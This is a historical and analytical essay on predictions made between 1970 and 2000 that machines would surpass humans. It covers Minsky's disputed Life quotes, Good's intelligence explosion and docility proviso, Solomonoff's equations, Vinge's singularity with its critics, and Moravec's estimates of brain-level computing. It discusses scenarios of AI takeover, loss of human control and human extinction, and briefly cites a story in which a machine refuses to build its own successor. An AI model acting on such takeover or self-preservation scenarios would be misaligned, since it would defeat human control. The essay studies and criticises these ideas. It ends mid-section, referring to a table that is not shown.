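# Early Futurist Scenarios of Superintelligent Machines and Human Subordination

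## Who made these predictions, and what they said could happen

Between 1970 and 2000, a small group of computer scientists, roboticists and science-fiction writers predicted that machines would overtake humans in intelligence and then run civilisation. Most of them worked in or near artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. They agreed far more about machines overtaking humans than about what would happen to humans afterwards. Some expected people to move their minds into computers, some expected the machines to look after people or ignore them, and several thought the human species might end.

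The texts are essays, popular books and interviews, with some arithmetic about computer speeds and hardly any experiments. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on AI as a threat to human survival, describes most of the thinking before 2000 as "extremely speculative" but credits it with a deep influence on later researchers. The astronomer Martin Rees was harsher, placing Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, two of the best-known predictors, at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe".

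The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned in *Darwin among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors, and he called for every machine to be destroyed. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas, includes both passages. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), that intelligent machines would supersede their makers as the next stage of evolution.

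### Five outcomes and three attitudes

*Absorption* means that human minds move into machines or merge with them, so that whatever remains of a person survives in hardware. The astronomer Robert Jastrow imagined a scientist's mind leaving the body for a computer. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people to merge with their computers during the twenty-first century.

*Subordination* is the condition in which humans survive but machines make the important decisions. One form is *custody*, in which the machines deliberately look after the humans. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as saying that machines might keep people as pets. *Subordination by dependence* requires no such intention. People hand over economic planning or military judgement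 because computers are faster, and later find that they cannot take it back. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, described a form of subordination that fits neither term well, in which machines rule and put humans to work.

Under *indifference*, the machines pursue their own purposes and ignore people, neither caring for them nor trying to harm them. Edward Fredkin, another MIT computer scientist, expected something like this. He thought machines would exchange thoughts so quickly that they would have little interest in talking to humans.

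*Extinction* could also happen without malice. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that if machines took over, people might become redundant and eventually die out while the society of machines carried on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also treated extinction as a real possibility, as did the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

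These categories overlap, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's predictions can be classed as extinction, absorption or custody, depending on the passage. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that the ratio of people to machines "approaches zero". That could be true even if ten billion people lived comfortably beside a vastly larger number of machines. But he added that the machines could store the information in human minds and genes and reconstitute a human community if needed, which makes sense only if the original community has gone. The same essay also describes mind transfer, the moving of a person's mind into a computer, as a way for people to keep up with the machines. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, held in Elon University's archive of predictions, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab summarised Moravec's view as humans going into retirement.

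Expecting an outcome is also different from wanting it. A writer who forecasts an outcome claims that it will happen, or probably will. A writer who warns of it also claims that it would be bad and that people can still do something about it. A writer who welcomes it claims that it would be good, or at least no great loss. Readers easily mistake a calm forecast of human extinction for approval and a vivid one for alarm.

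In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he was arguing that people should hurry to develop them. He expected a lethal virus or a large asteroid to arrive sooner or later, and argued that a bigger and more capable culture would have a better chance of dealing with it, whether or not its members were human. In his 1970 paper, Good treated the outcome as open. He proposed an association to study the implications of very intelligent machines and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, which suggests he thought a warning might still help.

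The table lists the main texts, the fate each author dwells on, and the attitude that comes through most strongly. Several entries in the last column are judgement calls.

| Year | Text | Author and profession | Fate of humans | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Remarks in *Life*, which he later disputed | Marvin Minsky, computer scientist | Dependence, then custody at best | Warning |
| 1970 | *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* | I. J. Good, mathematician and statistician | Service by machines, or redundancy and extinction | Warning |
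| 1976–78 | *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Displacement by machine heirs; absorption for those who choose it | Welcome |
| 1979 | Interview in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* | Edward Fredkin, computer scientist | Indifference | Forecast |
| 1981 | *The Enchanted Loom* | Robert Jastrow, astronomer | Absorption | Welcome |
| 1988 | *Mind Children* | Hans Moravec, roboticist | As in 1976–78, at book length | Welcome |
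| 1990 | *Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine* | Hugo de Garis, AI researcher | Possible extinction | Warning, from a man who wanted to build the machines |
| 1993 | *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | Possible extinction | Warning |
| 1997 | *March of the Machines* | Kevin Warwick, cybernetics professor | Subordination, with humans working for machines | Warning |
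| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Absorption | Welcome |
| 2000 | *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | Bill Joy, computer scientist | Extinction | Warning |

### What machines could do in the 1970s

The earliest of these authors were writing when machines were still very modest. The most famous was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, where the project ran from 1966 to 1972, according to Kuipers in *AI Magazine*. An operator typed an instruction, the robot's camera and range-finder supplied data about its surroundings, and a mainframe computer linked by radio worked out what to do. The robot could find its way around a room full of large objects, according to *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*, the Stanford News obituary of one of the project's leaders.

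Shakey's showpiece task was to push a block off a raised platform. The robot had no arm and could not climb, so its planning program had to find a ramp, have the robot push it against the platform, and send the robot up to push the block off. The operator's typed order did not mention a ramp, so the program had to work out that it needed one. SRI's photographs of the task date from October 1969. Descendants of Nilsson's methods for planning and route-finding are in use today, according to Stanford News, so the work was serious, but Shakey was very far from a machine that could be put in charge of anything.

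Games looked more promising. Darrach reported in 1970 that MIT's chess program, Mac Hack, could beat some gifted amateurs and would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open Championship against experts and class A players, the ranks just below master. It ran on a computer about twenty times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. A computer did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997, and American Heritage (2001) remarked that most people soon attributed even that win to a mass of calculation.

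Moravec, who recorded the Minnesota result, listed what else programs could do in the late 1970s. A checkers program occasionally beat champions. MIT's Mathlab did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people with experience in those fields. Other programs could interpret spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words, or decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. Programs did worst at seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people do without effort. Moravec blamed the hardware. He estimated that it was between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at such tasks, and he thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

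His forecast therefore rested on the expected growth of computing power, while the one that *Life* attributed to Minsky rested on a machine that would educate itself. Neither extrapolated from what Shakey did in Menlo Park, so pointing out how little the robot could do doesn't answer either argument.

### The *Life* article as evidence

Life, a mass-circulation American weekly, published Darrach's article in its 20 November 1970 issue. He describes following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looked into rooms, found the platform and carried out the block task. He quotes Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Other researchers told him that fifteen years was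 more likely, but he writes that all of them agreed such a machine would be built.

In the darker second half of the article, Darrach describes governments and companies handing their decisions to computers, and computers designing better computers in a spiral that Minsky feared "could get out of control". He quotes Minsky on why nobody could simply unplug such a system, and on Minsky's repeated warnings to the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research. But Darrach also reports that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, thought talk of computer autonomy was "cybernetic hoopla".

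The article is careless journalism. Darrach misspells Shakey's name as "Shaky" throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claims that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, lists all three mistakes and counters the third with the historian Daniel Crevier's remark that Shakey could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

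The people in the article made more serious complaints. Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his group was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If so, Darrach did not see the scene that opens the article. Photographs from 1969 show that the block task was real, so he may have based the scene on a film or somebody's description. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

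Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast, in a letter written as soon as he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser looked for earlier evidence of this and found Minsky citing McCarthy's estimate in 1981, but found nothing from around 1970. He also could not find the long rebuttal that McCorduck says Minsky wrote.

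Minsky's other statements support him on the three-to-eight-year figure. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected a substantial solution to the problem of AI "within a generation". In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, he remembered telling the film-maker Stanley Kubrick that the computers of 2001 would speak well but would probably not understand much of what they said. This evidence is somewhat weaker, because he was recalling in old age a prediction that had come true. Still, three to eight years is far shorter than any timescale in the statements he certainly made. He was also cautious about publicity before the article appeared. Electronics (1967) reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its science-fiction overtones.

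Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% twenty to fifty years, and 42% more than fifty. Researchers may have become less optimistic in the two years after Darrach's visit, but the fifteen-year estimate he called a "common remark" was probably common among the enthusiasts he visited and much less common in the wider field.

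Whether Minsky made the pets remark is harder to settle. The denials that Muehlhauser collected single out the three-to-eight-year forecast. Only McCorduck's account might also cover the pets remark, because it refers to quotations in the plural. There is no specific denial of the remark and no second witness to it. Darrach did not invent the fears around it, since Good had already published the argument about machines designing better machines. The article is good evidence of what a very large public read about AI in 1970, but it needs support from other sources as evidence of what Minsky thought.

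Most later writers have been less cautious, and the wording has changed. The Los Angeles Times (1997) printed the three-to-eight-year forecast as something Minsky "told Life magazine", four years after Crevier published the denial. Quotewise, a quotation website, presents the forecast, the remark about pets and the Pentagon warning as one speech, although they are pages apart in the article. A blog post, *This week in The History of AI*, drops a word from the forecast and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Even Muehlhauser's transcription replaces "begin to" with "able to" in Darrach's line about the machine educating itself.

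The oddest variant is in *American Heritage*, which dated the pets remark to 1967 and printed it as "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." The sentence directly follows Minsky's genuine prediction from that year, which may explain the date. It also reverses the meaning of the version in *Life*, in which people become pets if they are lucky.

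## The ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, described the spiral of computers designing better computers eleven years before Darrach did in 1970. His description appeared in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report based on a lecture he gave at an IBM research laboratory. Most of the report is about perceptrons, early learning machines made of artificial neurons. Just before the references, Good wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how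 the machines handled it, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size, so people might go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

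### Good's argument, step by step

The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Later writers usually say "superintelligence". His argument takes up a single short paragraph, and it has five steps:

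1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, which would produce an *intelligence explosion* and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

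People who quote the paragraph often stop before the proviso, as the film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI. Good is partly to blame, because he also left out the proviso when he repeated in his paper's conclusions that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

Good didn't expect people to know how to control an ultraintelligent machine, so they would have to ask it. This condition is odd because they could trust the answer only if the machine was already on their side, or at least willing to be honest with them. Good gives no method for ensuring this in the paper or in the 1959 report, though the report names the aim he wanted the machines to have.

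Step 3 also has a gap. By definition an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines, so it could improve on anything people would have designed, but it doesn't follow that it could improve on itself. People might struggle for decades to build a machine just above the human level and then find that the next improvement was too hard for the machine as well. Good's premises therefore don't support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

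Good considered whether a machine would want to be replaced. He noted a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good supported step 1 partly by guessing at costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He had already made a similar guess in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more than one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, but one with the potential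 of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the human-baby machine. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor.

Good gave no evidence for these prices. He admitted in a note that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, as some businesses and countries do, though he considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling. If it did, he thought the best hope of an explosive development in the sciences would be specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way through the ceiling.

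### Why survival seemed to depend on it

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good never listed the dangers he had in mind, but he wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that such machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as the social problems that the machines themselves would create.

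Barrat fills in the list with the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and suggests that Good remembered how computing machines had helped to defeat Germany. Barrat's inference about the wartime connection is reasonable, but the Cold War connection has better support because Good later mentioned it himself.

Good was far from sure that the machine would benefit humanity. Citing an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he added that this value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. Relying on such a machine for human survival made sense only if the prospects without it were poor, as many people in the early 1960s thought they were.

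By 1998 Good had changed his mind. The IEEE Computer Society gave him an award that year and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat reports that in it Good recalled writing the opening sentence about survival "during the Cold War" and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's former assistant after Good had died.

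### How long the redesigns take

Good was vague about how fast the explosion would be. In the 1962 essay he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything before it in any science, and he expected fields such as medicine to make major advances every month. But whether there is an explosion depends on how long each round of redesign takes compared with the one before.

Suppose that the first redesign takes two years, that each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before it, and that every redesign brings an equally large improvement. If *r* is below 1, all the redesigns finish within 2/(1 − *r*) years, however many there are. For example, if *r* is 0.5, they take two years, one year, six months and so on, and finish within four years. If *r* is 1, a new design arrives every two years. If *r* is 1.25, each redesign takes a quarter longer than the last, and progress slows down.

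| *r* | 1st redesign finished | 5th redesign finished | 10th redesign finished | All redesigns finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 3.9 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 2 years | 8.2 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.25 | 2 years | 16.4 years | 66.5 years | never |

In every row, machines design better machines, as Good assumed. Only the rows with *r* below 1 contain an explosion, so someone can accept Good's first three steps and reject the fourth.

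*r* may not stay the same. With *r* at 0.5, the twentieth redesign would take about two minutes, which is hard to believe if it involves making anything. A real process might begin with *r* below 1 and slow down once it reached some limit, and the important question would then be how much the machines had improved by that point. The size of the improvements matters too. If each were half as large as the last, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first.

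### Solomonoff's model of research that speeds itself up

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on how machines could learn from evidence, turned the idea into equations. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Once the latter machine existed, he expected people to copy it. Training the original would be expensive, but transferring its memory to another machine would be quick and cheap. Ten thousand copies would be about equal to the world's computer scientists.

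His model has three quantities. The size of the computer science community, people and machines together, is *c*. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start. The third, *R*, is the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first means that the community grows as fast as the money can buy new machines. The second means that computing power gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the original community would double the computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the rate he saw in 1985, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the two equations give:

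dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Since *c* appears squared, the community grows faster the larger it already is, and for any positive *R* it reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly makes each figure about a tenth of a year shorter.) He thought the middle case was realistic. It assumes that ten thousand human-equivalent machines cost $100 million and that spending on them is $10 million a year.

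He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations stop being valid before that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, which had happened so far only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He admitted that expecting undiscovered technologies to continue the trend was a faith based on past performance. Still, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

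In an afterthought, Solomonoff noted two possible errors that would partly cancel out. He might have underestimated the cost of a human-equivalent machine by a factor of three to ten. But he might also have overestimated how much machinery would match the computer science community, because the parts of one large machine could exchange ideas in full, while human scientists can share only what they put into words.

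The model produces an explosion because of the second equation. When the community doubles, computing costs halve in two years instead of four, so each halving takes less time than the one before and *r* is below 1. This holds only if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress and each halving is no harder than the last, and Solomonoff did not argue for either assumption.

The infinity disappears if every doubling of computing power per dollar makes the next doubling require twice as much research. The second equation then becomes d(ln x)/dt = A·c/x. In Solomonoff's middle case, the community would be a little under four times its original size after eleven years. From then on it would double about every five years, a rate that is fast by most standards but doesn't increase.

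### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview with him quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*. He put the idea into print in January 1983 in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that the world would pass far beyond human understanding when people created intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. This was partly a professional problem for Vinge as a novelist, because he said a writer could only set an intelligible story more than a century ahead by including a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

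Vinge made the full argument in a 1993 talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of that talk, Vinge (1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, any one of which would be enough. Computers might "wake up", or large computer networks might do so together with their users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The last two routes, which begin with improved humans, overlap with the idea of moving minds into machines.

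He explained the expected speed-up by comparing human thought with natural selection. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because variations have to be tested in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that could run such simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. It could also create even more intelligent entities in less time, perhaps in an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

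That last part is close to Good's view, which Vinge quotes at length, including the docility condition. But a singularity and an intelligence explosion are different events. Good was describing growth in machines' ability, while Vinge was describing the point at which something more intelligent than people starts to drive events and people can no longer foresee the result. Either could happen without the other. A single superhuman machine that never improved itself might still make the future unpredictable to people. And a rapid series of redesigns might have effects that people could foresee fairly well, for example if the machines pursued only goals that people had given them.

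Vinge also distinguished his idea from an earlier use of the word "singularity." The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his colleague John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching an "essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

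Vinge criticised Good for failing to pursue the most disturbing consequences of the runaway. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The criticism is fair to the passage Vinge quotes, since Good wrote there about keeping the machine under control, but less fair to Good's work in general, because in 1959 Good had already named extermination as one of two possible results.

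### Is the future really unknowable?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge and contributed one himself. The contributors disagreed about much, but several objected to the claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three meanings of "singularity": a very steep rise in technological progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought the first two could happen without the third. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world beyond the singularity, nobody would have reason to try to bring it about in a good way, because they couldn't tell what difference their efforts would make. He thought some predictions were fairly safe. For example, a superintelligence would probably begin to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and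 its builders' values would strongly influence what it made there.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that people could at least rule some things out. Even a superintelligence almost certainly couldn't send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve certain problems efficiently. He wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about politics or economics in such a world, though he noted that forecasters are already bad at predicting those.

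Hanson disputed the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, use general language and explain complicated things to one another, so he saw little reason to suppose that they couldn't understand how a more intelligent mind works. He expected the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than disappear behind Vinge's "opaque wall".

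These objections are strong against the claim that the future is completely unknowable, and Vinge himself didn't keep to it. The same essay contains guesses about the world after the singularity, including one that superhuman minds might keep humanlike components for routine jobs. It is still plausible that a world run by more intelligent beings would be harder to predict than one run by people, but that is a much weaker reason for giving up on forecasts.

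### What could keep r at 1 or above

Hanson also objected to the idea of the explosion itself. Many people, he wrote, picture an engineer who makes himself 1% smarter, uses the extra intelligence to make the next improvement faster, and so on without limit. They assume that each further 1% is as hard to find as the last. Hanson expected engineers to make the easiest improvements first, leaving the harder ones for later. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and extra years of schooling eventually bring in less. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but more and more slowly. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

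His most telling example comes from computing. For decades engineers had used better and better computers to design chips, which made the engineers much "smarter" in practice, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up. The engineers improved and their work got harder at about the same rate, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 1. This is direct evidence against the second of Solomonoff's equations, and better evidence about *r* than anything Good or Vinge offered.

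It doesn't settle the matter, because human engineers were still doing much of the work. Unlike a company's best chip designer, Solomonoff's machines could be copied ten thousand times. Suddenly adding that many researchers might outpace the growing difficulty for a while. Hanson thought growth rates might well rise with the size of the world economy, but he argued that this process had been going on for thousands of years and so gave no reason to expect anything faster than the existing trend.

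Vinge expected hardware improvements to begin levelling off in the early 2000s if people proved unable to automate design work. There would be some very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. Hanson's slowdown has the same cause, in that design problems get harder faster than designers improve, but he considered this normal, while Vinge treated it as the alternative to a runaway.

The philosopher Max More, another of the contributors, thought the outside world would limit the speed of change. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change much, it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at ordinary speed. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and accepted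 that millions of fast machine minds working together would bring impressive improvements.

The strength of More's objection depends on what the machines are redesigning. New chips require factories, so More is surely right to rule out a two-minute redesign there. A program that rewrites its own code may face much less delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer enthusiastic about the singularity, replied that the runaway would take place in software and might last a fraction of a second. He gave no evidence for this extreme figure, but he had identified the case to which More's objection applies least. Even there, somebody or something has to check that the new program is better than the old one. Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about computing and society, observed that this checking could be slow when a mistake would be dangerous, as in software for nuclear power stations or heart transplants.

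A further difficulty is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a designer can increase. Chislenko imagined researchers who had modeled the intelligence of an insect and then acquired a million times more memory and speed. He wrote that they would get only a lot of very fast insects. Vinge similarly suggested that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, might not add up to a single human insight. He therefore distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. Once there is a human-level program, cheaper and faster hardware leads fairly directly to the weak form, but nobody in this debate explained how to get from there to the strong form.

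The objection seriously weakens Good's cost estimates. Good places the lizard, the baby and the baby Newton on a single scale of intelligence, which a designer moves up by spending more money. If there is no such scale, doubling the budget may not produce ultraintelligence. The objection doesn't affect Good's definition, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity is ahead however anyone measures intelligence. An explosion may not even require a machine that capable. A machine that was hopeless at poetry or politics could still set off a series of redesigns if it was good enough at designing machines.

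## Cheap computing power and replacement by competition

Hans Moravec thought that even machines no cleverer than people would displace them, because the machines would cost less. He also expected machines to design better machines, but his forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He worked out the argument in the 1970s as a graduate student at Stanford, where he was trying to make a computer steer a vehicle by television camera. He repeated it with larger numbers in *Mind Children* (1988).

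The version in Moravec's 1976–78 essay has five steps:

1. Within about ten years computers will have as much processing power as a human brain, and programmers will keep up. Machines will then reach *human equivalence*, which means that they match people's overall mental performance.
2. Such machines will cost far less to make and maintain than people do. They will also work without rest, and engineers can specialise them for particular jobs.
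3. Machines that work as engineers and programmers will make their successors cleverer and cheaper.
4. Societies compete, and those that can keep up the fastest expansion eventually dominate.
5. A society with more machines per person expands faster, so the ratio of people to machines approaches zero.

Moravec's argument applies to obedient machines as well as hostile ones. He wrote that people would be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made".

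Moravec thought the difference in cost between people and machines would matter most in space. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), a companion to an earlier essay, compares the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon for $40 billion, with the Viking programme, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. Moravec imagined solar-powered factories in the asteroids where robots would mine metal and build more robots. People there would need air, shielding and a substitute for gravity. In the earlier essay, he called the human part of such a society a "parasitic drag".

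### How much computing a brain does

Moravec based the first step on eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signals as pictures of a million points, or pixels, arriving ten times a second. By his figures, the visual cortex, which processes sight, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as bringing out edges. He therefore assumed that the cortex performs a thousand operations on each million-pixel picture, or 10,000 operations a second.

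The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10. Even with a tightly written program, it needed at least 160 seconds for one of these operations:

10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

A PDP-10 was thus 1.6 million times too slow to see as people do. Moravec divided this figure by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. In the companion essay, Moravec wrote that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so matching a whole brain would take about a million PDP-10s.

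He checked this with a general measure of computing power. If a device can move to any of *N* equally likely states, and each move takes *t* seconds, its power is (log₂ *N*)/*t* bits per second. A rock has zero power because its next state is predictable. The PDP-10 had about 8.5 million bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He described this as about a million times the PDP-10's power, though his figures give a ratio of nearly five million.

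The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks, because the first depends on the cortex computing as intensively as the retina, and the second on a neuron being a simple switch. The general measure also counts how many things a device might do next, whether or not any of them is useful, so a flask of colliding gas molecules would score far higher in computing power than a brain.

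Moravec noted that $1,000 would buy the parts for a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million would buy parts for a thousand. The cost of electronic switching had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. The faster fall would come because manufacturers were beginning to put processors into stoves, televisions and cars. At those rates, $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by about 1988. In the companion essay, he assumed only the usual rate of decline and expected a $10 million machine by the start of the twenty-first century.

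The faster forecast was far too high. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave the 1990 price of 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) as $1,000, so $1 million bought about a thousandth of the power he had predicted.

### From one trillion operations to a hundred trillion

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimate of the brain's computing power had grown. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could produce the hardware in ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that no such project was coming, and he based his later forecasts on ordinary computers getting cheaper.

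| Estimate | Operations per second for a whole brain | Basis | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 trillion | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | $1 million machine by about 1988, or $10 million machine by about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Retina, scaled up by volume | Home computer before 2030 |

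Moravec calculated the 1998 figure from the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. He knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

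His estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but he still expected a cheap machine by about 2030 because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. The power available for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s instead of every two years. Falling prices also reduce the effect of errors in this kind of forecast. If the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, somebody who underestimates the brain by a factor of a hundred will predict a date only ten years too early.

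Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that made it equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he gave no independent reason for choosing a thirtieth. If he had chosen a tenth or a hundredth, the same match would have supported a different estimate.

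### The forecast dates

Several other writers of the period gave dates. Muehlhauser collected those of Good and Minsky and found that such forecasts became rare after 1970. A search for published individual predictions of human-level AI turned up only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's. All three extrapolated from computing power. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec added dates for robots.

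The table separates hardware forecasts from forecasts about what machines would be able to do. Vinge's entry comes from his 1993 talk, in which he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.
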